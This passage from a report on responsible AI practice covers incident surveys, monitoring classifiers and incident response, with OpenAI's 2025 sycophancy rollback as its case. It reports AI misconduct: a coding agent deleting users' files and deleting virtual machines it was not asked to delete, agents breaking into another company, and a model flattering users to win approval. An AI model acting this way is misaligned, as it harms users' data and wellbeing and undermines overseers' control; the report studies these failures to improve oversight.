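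De Miguel Velázquez argues in *Beyond Templates* that impact assessments wrongly assume a shared idea of harm, but this claim still needs testing. The paper is a research proposal with no results, although its abstract describes a survey and interviews in the present tense. De Miguel Velázquez planned an online survey and interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, mainly with people who design safety evaluations or work on responsible AI. The idea came partly from teaching ethics at an AI organisation, where some practitioners worried most about human-level AI and competition with China, and others about bias and over-reliance.

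The proposal also points to a weakness in the evidence for assessment tools. It cites a 2024 review by Berman, Goyal and Madaio, who found that researchers often evaluate such tools by how easy they are to use, not by whether they achieve their purpose.

Some completed research supports the idea that people differ in what they look for. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In one of them, Jakesch and colleagues (2022) found that the US public prioritized transparency, accountability and privacy more than AI practitioners did. In another, Di (2023) found that US practitioners worried about big data reinforcing racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more hopeful that it would narrow income gaps between regions. These studies show that values differ,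 but they don't show how much the differences change what people write in an assessment.

### What organisations say about their own incidents

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey of organisations that the AI Index conducted with the consultancy McKinsey. The survey had two rounds, labelled 2024 and 2025, although the second ran from December 2025 to January 2026. In each round, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Among these, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share reporting one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

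The organisations also rated their own response to incidents:

| Rating | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 28% | 18% |
| Good | 39% | 24% |
| Satisfactory | 19% | 32% |
| Needs improvement | 13% | 21% |
| Insufficient | 2% | 5% |

These ratings come only from respondents who had incidents, although Stanford HAI describes them as ratings by "organizations". McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that almost 60% of respondents "who experienced incidents" gave a satisfactory or negative rating, which matches the 58% in the last three rows for 2025. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in that round, so if 8% had incidents, the ratings come from about 40. The earlier round, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, had more than 750 respondents, which implies about 60 with incidents.

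On those numbers, "excellent" ratings fell from about 17 organisations to seven. Even if both groups were random samples, the margin of error on the fall of ten percentage points would be about 16 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The combined share of "excellent" and "good" ratings fell by 25 points, from 67% to 42%. This is better evidence that confidence declined, because the margin of error is about 19 points. The rise in organisations with three to five incidents only just exceeds its margin of error.

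A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a worse response. An organisation that has dealt with four incidents may judge itself more strictly than one that has dealt with only one. The respondents were also responsible for or had expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, so some were probably rating their own work.

The 8% is even harder to interpret. The survey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm, and somebody has to notice the harm before an organisation can report it. The benefits office, for example, would truthfully have answered "no" until it opened the legal-aid adviser's letter, more than two months after the first claimant missed a payment. An organisation that looks harder for harm may therefore report more incidents than a careless one. In each round, another 3% to 5% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had had an incident.

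More organisations now have policies. The share without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, but fewer organisations act on a risk than recognise it:

| Risk, 2025 | Consider it relevant | Actively reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |

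The share working to reduce fairness risks fell from 29% to 22% between the rounds, even as policies became more common. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as "actively reduce", which could mean anything from a weekly check of answers to a paragraph in a staff handbook.

A quarter of respondents in 2025 said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17%. That is odd, because only 8% reported any incidents in either round. Some may have had incidents earlier, or counted lesser problems that fall outside the OECD definition. Others may have assumed their policies worked because nothing seemed to have gone wrong.

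McKinsey also scores the maturity of organisations' practices on four levels. At level 2, an organisation is still building responsible practices into its work, and at level 4, those practices are comprehensive and fully in operation. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. Respondents most often named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle (59%), followed by limited resources or budgets (48%). The survey had no responses from China.

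### Which stages do teams cover best and worst?

Deng and colleagues found that practice has improved. In studies published before about 2022, many developers had never tested for bias, or had done so only after a public complaint. More recent studies describe regular procedures, internal audits and staff hired for the work. In one of these, Vaast in 2023 re-interviewed 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, and they felt that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Because the same people were interviewed both times, a change of sample can't explain the result, but the interviews still record only impressions.

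Almost all of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, but the review's findings are unflattering to industry. In more than 120 of the studies, companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other development work.

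A questionnaire could count people as dealing with bias even if they don't understand their fairness tests or use fixes that may not work. Studies of how people use their tools have found both problems. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found practitioners who applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other information.

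Testing a model's outputs before release is the best-covered stage. Gao and colleagues' interviewees mentioned this practice most, and Deng and colleagues found that most tools support it. Teams also pay attention to data they handle themselves, which scored highest in Gao and colleagues' survey.

Data prepared by other people gets less attention. Companies often hire outside workers to label examples, such as by marking which messages are abusive. These workers may notice that an instruction is biased, but they have few ways to tell the developers. Developers also have few tools for checking the labelling process. Deng and colleagues also found too little support for recording early choices, such as what problem a system should solve and which data to use.

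The evidence on design is mixed. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that consider bias while still defining the problem, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. Both can be true, because a team may think early about bias in its own data and still adopt another company's model with little checking. Some of the recent studies also focused on fairness specialists, who are likely to consider bias earlier than an ordinary product team. Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that organisations struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because the guidelines were not tied to particular stages of development.

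A few researchers have built tools for the early stages. Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms while making a first prototype with a language model. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool for a particular stage, industry or type of system.

After release, teams again examine harms less thoroughly. Deng and colleagues found that companies have begun to involve users in testing and to record the failures they report, but usually only after the main features are settled, and through intermediaries such as customer support. These intermediaries rarely ask users about harm. If a claimant complains to the makers of the benefits chatbot, for example, a support worker might record the complaint as a question about income limits and close it.

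Updates and withdrawal are the least studied stages. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 83% agreed that monitoring and maintaining a model was a challenge. Interviewees said that users' questions change over time and that a reported fault can be hard to reproduce. The researchers' list of practices does not include withdrawing a system, so it is unclear whether teams plan for users who depend on a product or keep the records a later inquiry would need.

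Examination of harms tends to be weakest where work passes from one group to another: from the laboratory to the firm that adopts its model, from annotators to engineers, and from users to the people who could fix a fault. The streaming company's teams had this problem with systems that colleagues owned. Deng and colleagues describe it in products built on large models, where the laboratory and the firm each lack information the other holds. Training each team separately would not solve the problem.

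Company size also matters, since startups in the reviewed studies often had no specialists and felt they had to release quickly to survive. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI that classify or predict, such as systems that score loan applications, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. They call for studies inside the largest laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where commercial pressure and the stakes may both be higher.

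## How do companies learn that a live system is doing harm?

After release, a company can use software to monitor conversations with its system. It can also hear about harm from users, deployers, its own staff, outside researchers, reporters and courts. These channels pick up different harms, so a company that relies on only one or two can miss a serious problem.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI learned that its chatbot, ChatGPT, was doing harm. In March 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them better than any human being and was revealing deep truths about the universe. They did not write to complain. OpenAI already had an investigations team looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and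 child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### Automated classifiers

People cannot read everything ChatGPT's users write, so OpenAI relies on classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories. To build one, a developer typically defines a problem and has people label examples of it. The developer then trains or instructs a model to score new conversations, and chooses the score at which the system alerts a reviewer or blocks an answer. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but raises more false alarms.

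OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Some classifiers track a model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks outputs that break the rules. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations, since someone could split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

Classifiers can find things users would never report, such as their own attempts to plan an attack. But someone has to think of a problem before a classifier can be built to detect it. A classifier for abusive language would miss the benefits chatbot's old income limit. The company also has to monitor the right activity and act on the alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' break-in at another AI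 company until a week later.

### Why most alarms about a rare problem are false

By November 2025, OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number at 1.2 million people.

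OpenAI did not give the error rates of its detection system with these figures. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the users who show such signs. Suppose it also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With exactly 800 million users, a week's results would be:

| | Signs present | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
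| Flagged | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 9,068,000 |
| Not flagged | 120,000 | 790,812,000 | 790,932,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 798,800,000 | 800,000,000 |

The classifier's precision is the share of flagged users who really show the signs:

1,080,000 ÷ 9,068,000 ≈ 12%

The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of the people without signs, but there are about 666 such people for every person with signs, so nearly nine in ten alarms are false. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

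How much these false flags matter depends on how the company responds to them. If ChatGPT only shows the number of a crisis line, eight million unnecessary messages may be acceptable. If a person spends two minutes on each flagged user, the company needs more than 7,500 full-time reviewers. Alerting a family member or the police based on this classifier alone would usually be a mistake.

A second classifier that examines only the flagged users can help. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Precision rises to about 71%, but the two classifiers together miss 228,000 people instead of 120,000. This calculation assumes that the classifiers make unrelated errors, but both might wrongly flag a novelist's draft about suicide.

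The same errors make it hard to estimate how common a problem is. The first classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. A company that knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives the right answer, 0.15%. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 1.1% rather than 1%, the same number of flags implies a true share of about 0.04%, or 300,000 people instead of 1.2 million. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its figures significantly.

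Even a perfect classifier of this kind would count people in distress whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and a good answer may have helped some of them. OpenAI therefore also has to judge the answers. It estimated that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of answers that fell short of its standards had dropped by 65%, but it didn't give the rate in live use before or after the drop. The clinicians who rated its models' answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is partly a matter of opinion. A conversation log also doesn't record what a user did after closing the app.

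### Usage analysis that protects privacy

A company can also study what people use a system for without staff reading their conversations. In one design, a language model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This can reveal unexpected uses. For example, the makers of the benefits chatbot might discover that people in a neighbouring city were asking it about their own benefits.

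The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare harms. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the chatbot gives 20 wrong answers a week because of the old income limit, the group will not appear until the third week. Analysts would then see a group about part-time earnings, but they could not tell from it that the answers were wrong.

Consent also limits what companies can learn. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had it write new replies in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. Based on these, the company forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy. The sample included only text conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who discuss their health or their marriage may be less willing to give that permission.

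*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) mentions another approach: people donate their conversations to researchers. Donors choose to take part, so they may not be typical either.

### Users' complaints and the deleted files

Users are good at noticing harm that is sudden and obviously caused by the system. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and programmers could use it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which can run commands on their computers. The next day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in a Mac's home directory, which holds a user's personal files. Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a production database, one that a live product depends on. *OpenAI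 GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from three developers by 15 July.

Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, explained the deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 July. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". The fault occurred most often when users gave Codex full access to their computers and ran it without an automatic review of risky actions or a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that tells programs where to find the home directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

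Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reported that Sottiaux added that this should not happen even in full-access mode, and that it happened "extremely rarely". OpenAI promised to change the model's instructions, guide users towards safer settings, add safeguards and publish a detailed account of the cause. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported on 20 August that the company had fixed the bug.

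OpenAI had partly foreseen the problem, warning in the system card that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than the previous model, although still rarely. In one case inside the company, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking. The July deletions were somewhat different, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* treats them as examples of the same behaviour. In the cases Sottiaux described, Sol deleted the wrong folder by mistake rather than choosing a new target. OpenAI knew that Sol could be destructive, but it was users who found out that it was erasing their home directories.

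"Extremely rarely" is hard to check without knowing how many people used Codex in that mode and how many lost files. Some people with good backups probably never complained. Shumer's post also reached millions of people, and a less prominent user might have waited longer for an answer. OpenAI takes complaints about Codex on a public issue tracker. In one of them, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger blamed a later model, GPT-6 Sol, for damage costing more than $10,000. Nobody has confirmed that account. The complaint is entry number 59,060, which gives some idea of how much staff have to sort through.

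Other companies' models make similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes one by Anthropic's Claude.

Complaints are much less useful when users do not realise that anything is wrong. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, after removing identifying details. But a claimant who believes the benefits chatbot's wrong answer will not flag it, and the people who emailed Altman in March 2025 were delighted with ChatGPT. Many users did dislike the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released that April, and their complaints led the company to withdraw it within days.

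### Deployers and downloadable models

A deployer can often see consequences that don't appear in any conversation. The benefits office, for example, can see that fewer part-time workers are applying, but it may blame the weather, a new form or its own staff before it suspects the chatbot.

Information can also fail to pass between companies. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo, a language-learning company that built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both the product maker and the host, the company that runs the model on its servers, receive data about the product's use. But users and product makers often expect the host not to look at their data, although it may still analyse the data anonymously for safety.

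A downstream developer may also hesitate to report a problem that could cost it access to the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's researchers looked more closely at Replika, an app for creating AI companions, when its use surged during the pandemic. One former OpenAI researcher recalled distraught users writing in online forums that they needed their Replika companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

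Developers see even less when they release open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the developer can't recall the copies. If a customer runs the model through a cloud company, that company receives the usage data, but the developer may not. No outside host receives any data when a hospital or a hobbyist runs the model on their own hardware. Without conversations to classify, the developer has to rely on what users, researchers and reporters make public.

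Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, not only model developers. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one device to the next. Such a worm can run entirely on local models, without sending the developer any data.

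In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt list the decentralised use of open models as one of five main challenges in documenting what models do after release. They recommend research into ways to collect the information, which suggests that no good method exists yet.

### Staff who raise concerns

Employees may recognise a hazard years before anyone can prove harm. In about 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the company's technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Colleagues debated the issue, and some argued that adults should be free to use companion chatbots as they liked.

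OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff take a safety concern to the compliance department or an anonymous reporting line when ordinary discussion is not enough. They can also go straight to an outside authority, such as the California attorney general, without telling the company. The policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether someone broke a law or company rule. For a safety concern, compliance staff and experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. An employee who suspected that ChatGPT was hurting teenagers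 could therefore learn that the right managers had considered the concern, even if no one had established whether it was true.

### Bug bounties and flaw reports from outsiders

Software companies have long paid bug bounties to people who report security holes. An AI bounty might pay for a jailbreak that works on many forbidden questions. A company can check such a report by trying the jailbreak itself. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again.

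Many harmful flaws do not fit this model. Suppose a researcher finds that the benefits chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in broken English. This flaw involves no security breach. One bad answer proves little, so the researcher needs to ask hundreds of test questions, which might break the company's terms of use and get the researcher's account suspended. The fault may also come from the laboratory's AI model, in which case other products probably share it.

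*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would submit standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies could reproduce problems and decide which to handle first. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. New shared infrastructure would pass each report to every organisation that the flaw might affect. In the benefits example, the laboratory, the software firm and other firms using the same model would all receive the report.

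Outsiders can show that a flaw exists, but without access to logs they usually can't tell how often it harms anyone. Their tests can still contradict a company's account of its safeguards. In October 2026 the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had introduced in August, did not work as intended.

### Reporters and courts

Reporters can connect cases that look isolated to the people involved. The *New York Times* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are weak evidence of how common such crises are, because reporters find people who come forward or whose families do. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate gives a better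 idea of scale but doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

Lawsuits can reveal details that would otherwise stay private, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. A lawsuit can also push a company to respond in public. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI four months later, in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, though it may have known this already.

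On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits.

The eight states rely on consumer protection law, so they argue in part that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. The states also blame OpenAI for AI agents that broke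 into other companies' systems. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". On the agents, it said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July break-in.

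A state can sue over harm to many people who could not afford a lawyer individually, but lawsuits are a slow way to find out about a problem. Fortune notes that the states' allegations against OpenAI may all concern events before the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. The states respond that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. OpenAI will probably have replaced that version too by the time a court decides.

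## What does a company do after it finds a harm?

Once a company learns that a live system is hurting people, it has to judge how serious the problem is, limit the damage, find the cause, fix it and tell the people affected. Computer security teams call this work incident response, and most guidance for AI adapts their methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its general guideline for it, SP 800-61, in April 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, then built on that guideline in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

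OpenAI went through most of these steps in April 2025, when it withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | Released the update |
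| The following weekend | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer one |

### Triage

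Triage is deciding which problems to deal with first. CoSAI advises teams to confirm that an incident is real, find out which users and parts of the system it affects, and prioritize it based on its severity, its spread, its effect on customers and any legal consequences. In a failure mode and effects analysis, a team has to estimate how likely a failure is. By the time of triage the failure has happened, so the number of people affected and whether it is still going on matter more than likelihood.

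A single report may not show how many people a harm has affected. When the benefits office opens the legal-aid adviser's letter on 10 June, it learns of a few part-time workers who missed payments. The office might give the letter low priority unless somebody checks how many people have asked the chatbot about part-time earnings since March.

The GPT-4o update was hard to rate for a different reason. Most users got some undeserved praise, which is at most a small harm, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was also supporting delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the update gives a severity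 rating or an estimate of how many people were harmed.

Somebody also needs the authority to act. In CoSAI's example, an "incident commander" is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, after consulting the legal department, and an engineer carries it out. The legal department is accountable for what the company tells the public. Assigning these roles is harder when several organisations share a system. The benefits office may want to switch off the chatbot and find that only the software firm can do it. In the opinion piece *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on data and security, suggests writing AI incident response into contracts with suppliers.

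### Containment

Containment limits the damage before the company knows the cause. The company chooses a method based on what it can do without in the meantime, as the benefits chatbot example shows.

| Measure | What the office or firm would do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limit the number of conversations per hour | People who get through still receive wrong answers |
| Withdrawing a feature | Stop the chatbot from answering questions about eligibility | The telephone queues grow again |
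| Human review | Have a caseworker approve every negative answer | Claimants wait longer |
| Rollback | Restore an earlier version | The earlier version uses the same old income limit |

On Sunday night, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A company can do this quickly because it does not have to retrain or replace the model, and OpenAI says the change was meant to reduce much of the harm. OpenAI then fully rolled back the model, which took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

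A rollback only fixes a fault that the earlier version did not have. GPT-4o's previous version was less sycophantic, but OpenAI's leaders had received puzzling emails in March, before the April update, from users who thought ChatGPT was revealing deep truths. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's explanations, argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while and that the update made this much worse. Restoring the old version ended the sudden deterioration but could not have removed whatever caused the earlier cases.

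### Keeping evidence

Some containment measures destroy evidence. For chatbots that remember earlier conversations, CoSAI's list of containment measures includes resetting the memory and deleting the conversation history, but these may be the only records of what the chatbot told people. CoSAI therefore advises investigators to copy the evidence first, including the model's weights and the databases it uses. Hengesbaugh similarly notes that a company can easily lose prompts, outputs and the memory of AI agents if it has not planned how to save them.

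CoSAI suggests recording the time of each exchange, who took part, the question and answer, the model version, the documents the system retrieved and any tools it used. For the benefits chatbot, the retrieved documents would be the most useful because they would show the old income limit. The model version would help the firm rule out a change the laboratory had made to the model.

Investigators need the original answers because they may not be able to produce them again. Most ordinary programs give the same result whenever they receive the same input, so an engineer can repeat a fault and watch it happen. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose that it gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in 50. An engineer who asks the question 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing that answer:

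0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The engineer would need to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A user may therefore be right about a fault that the company "could not reproduce." For the same reason, 20 good answers in a row after a repair would be very weak evidence that the fault was gone.

Keeping everything is expensive, and the benefits chatbot's logs would contain details of people's earnings, families and perhaps health. CoSAI acknowledges that storage is limited and recommends that companies decide what to keep when they design the system, and put privacy controls on the logs. A company that waits until after an incident to decide may already have deleted what it needs.

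### Tracing a fault to training

Engineers can often trace an ordinary software fault to a particular line of code. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can point to the one that makes it flatter people, so investigators have to work backwards from the behaviour to the training that probably encouraged it.

In its first account, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called that account "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second account and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

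The second account explains how OpenAI updates its models. The company first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

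The April update combined several changes, including some that involved user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on user approval. User approval counts for 20% of the total score, and two proposed changes would each raise that share by 15 percentage points.

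| Version | Weight of users' approval | Score of frank answer | Score of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| With either change alone | 35% | 6.95 | 6.4 |
| With both changes | 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

A team that tested either change alone would find that the model still preferred frankness, but with both changes, training begins to reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as a model seeking human approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers, without improving those answers.

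OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". To find out which changes did, it could train versions of the model with different combinations of them. Testing every combination would take at least 16 versions, because the update had more than three changes. Neither account reports such an experiment. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

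### Why the tests missed it

A root-cause analysis also has to explain why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's standard tests of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

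These testers did not explicitly warn of sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its required pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, with some on subjects such as suicide and health.

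OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few expert testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, since experts often disagree about tone and a company that let every vague doubt block a release would release very little. But the A/B test was a poor reason to dismiss these doubts. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the model's training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Of the checks in this case, only the expert testing picked up the problem.

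CoSAI recommends holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving an incident. The review is "blameless", on the theory that people will speak more openly if they don't fear punishment. Participants reconstruct the sequence of events and look for weaknesses in the organisation's methods. OpenAI published its longer account within a week of finishing the release and did not name anyone as responsible.

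### Repair, and checks before resuming

After the rollback, OpenAI promised six changes to its process:

- Treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results look good.
- In some cases, let volunteers try a model before general release.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing.
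- Improve its standard tests and A/B tests.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave.
- Announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. That promise and the first one on the list directly address what went wrong in April, and an auditor with access to the company's records could check whether it kept them. Promises to "improve" something or "give more weight" to it are too vague to check. CoSAI recommends giving every action from a review an owner and a deadline. OpenAI's published list includes neither, though the company may have set them internally.

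Repairing a model is risky because fixing one fault can create another. OpenAI's April update was itself meant to improve GPT-4o by making its personality more intuitive. If OpenAI then penalised flattery too heavily, the model might become needlessly critical or contradict people who were right. If the firm behind the benefits chatbot told it to call someone ineligible only when certain, it might give no one a clear answer, and the people who most need help would be back in the telephone queue.

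For this reason, a company has to repeat its other tests as well as the one the model failed. CoSAI recommends checking performance, robustness and fairness, and trying to reproduce the original problem. It also advises restoring the service in stages, with closer monitoring and approval from company leaders at important points. Releasing a repaired model to a few users first limits the damage if the repair fails. But OpenAI had also tried the April update on a small group, and drew the wrong conclusion because it was not measuring flattery.

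### Telling the people affected

OpenAI admitted that it had also communicated badly. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about them. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had become unusually enthusiastic had no easy way to learn why.

The two public accounts gave users a general explanation of what had happened, but neither mentions any attempt to contact individuals who might have acted on a bad answer, such as a person whom the model had encouraged to quit a job or stop taking medicine. Identifying them would have been hard and might have required staff to read private conversations. Still, people who had come to believe ChatGPT's praise probably weren't checking OpenAI's blog for a correction.

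The benefits office may be able to match the chatbot's logs to claimants. It could then write to each person the chatbot had wrongly turned away, invite them to apply, and pay them the benefits they had missed. A notice on the chatbot's web page would not reach people who had stopped visiting it. CoSAI advises companies to prepare message templates before an incident and to give users a way to respond. Companies may also have to notify the authorities, sometimes within days.

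### The ten federal practices

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA arranged their ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
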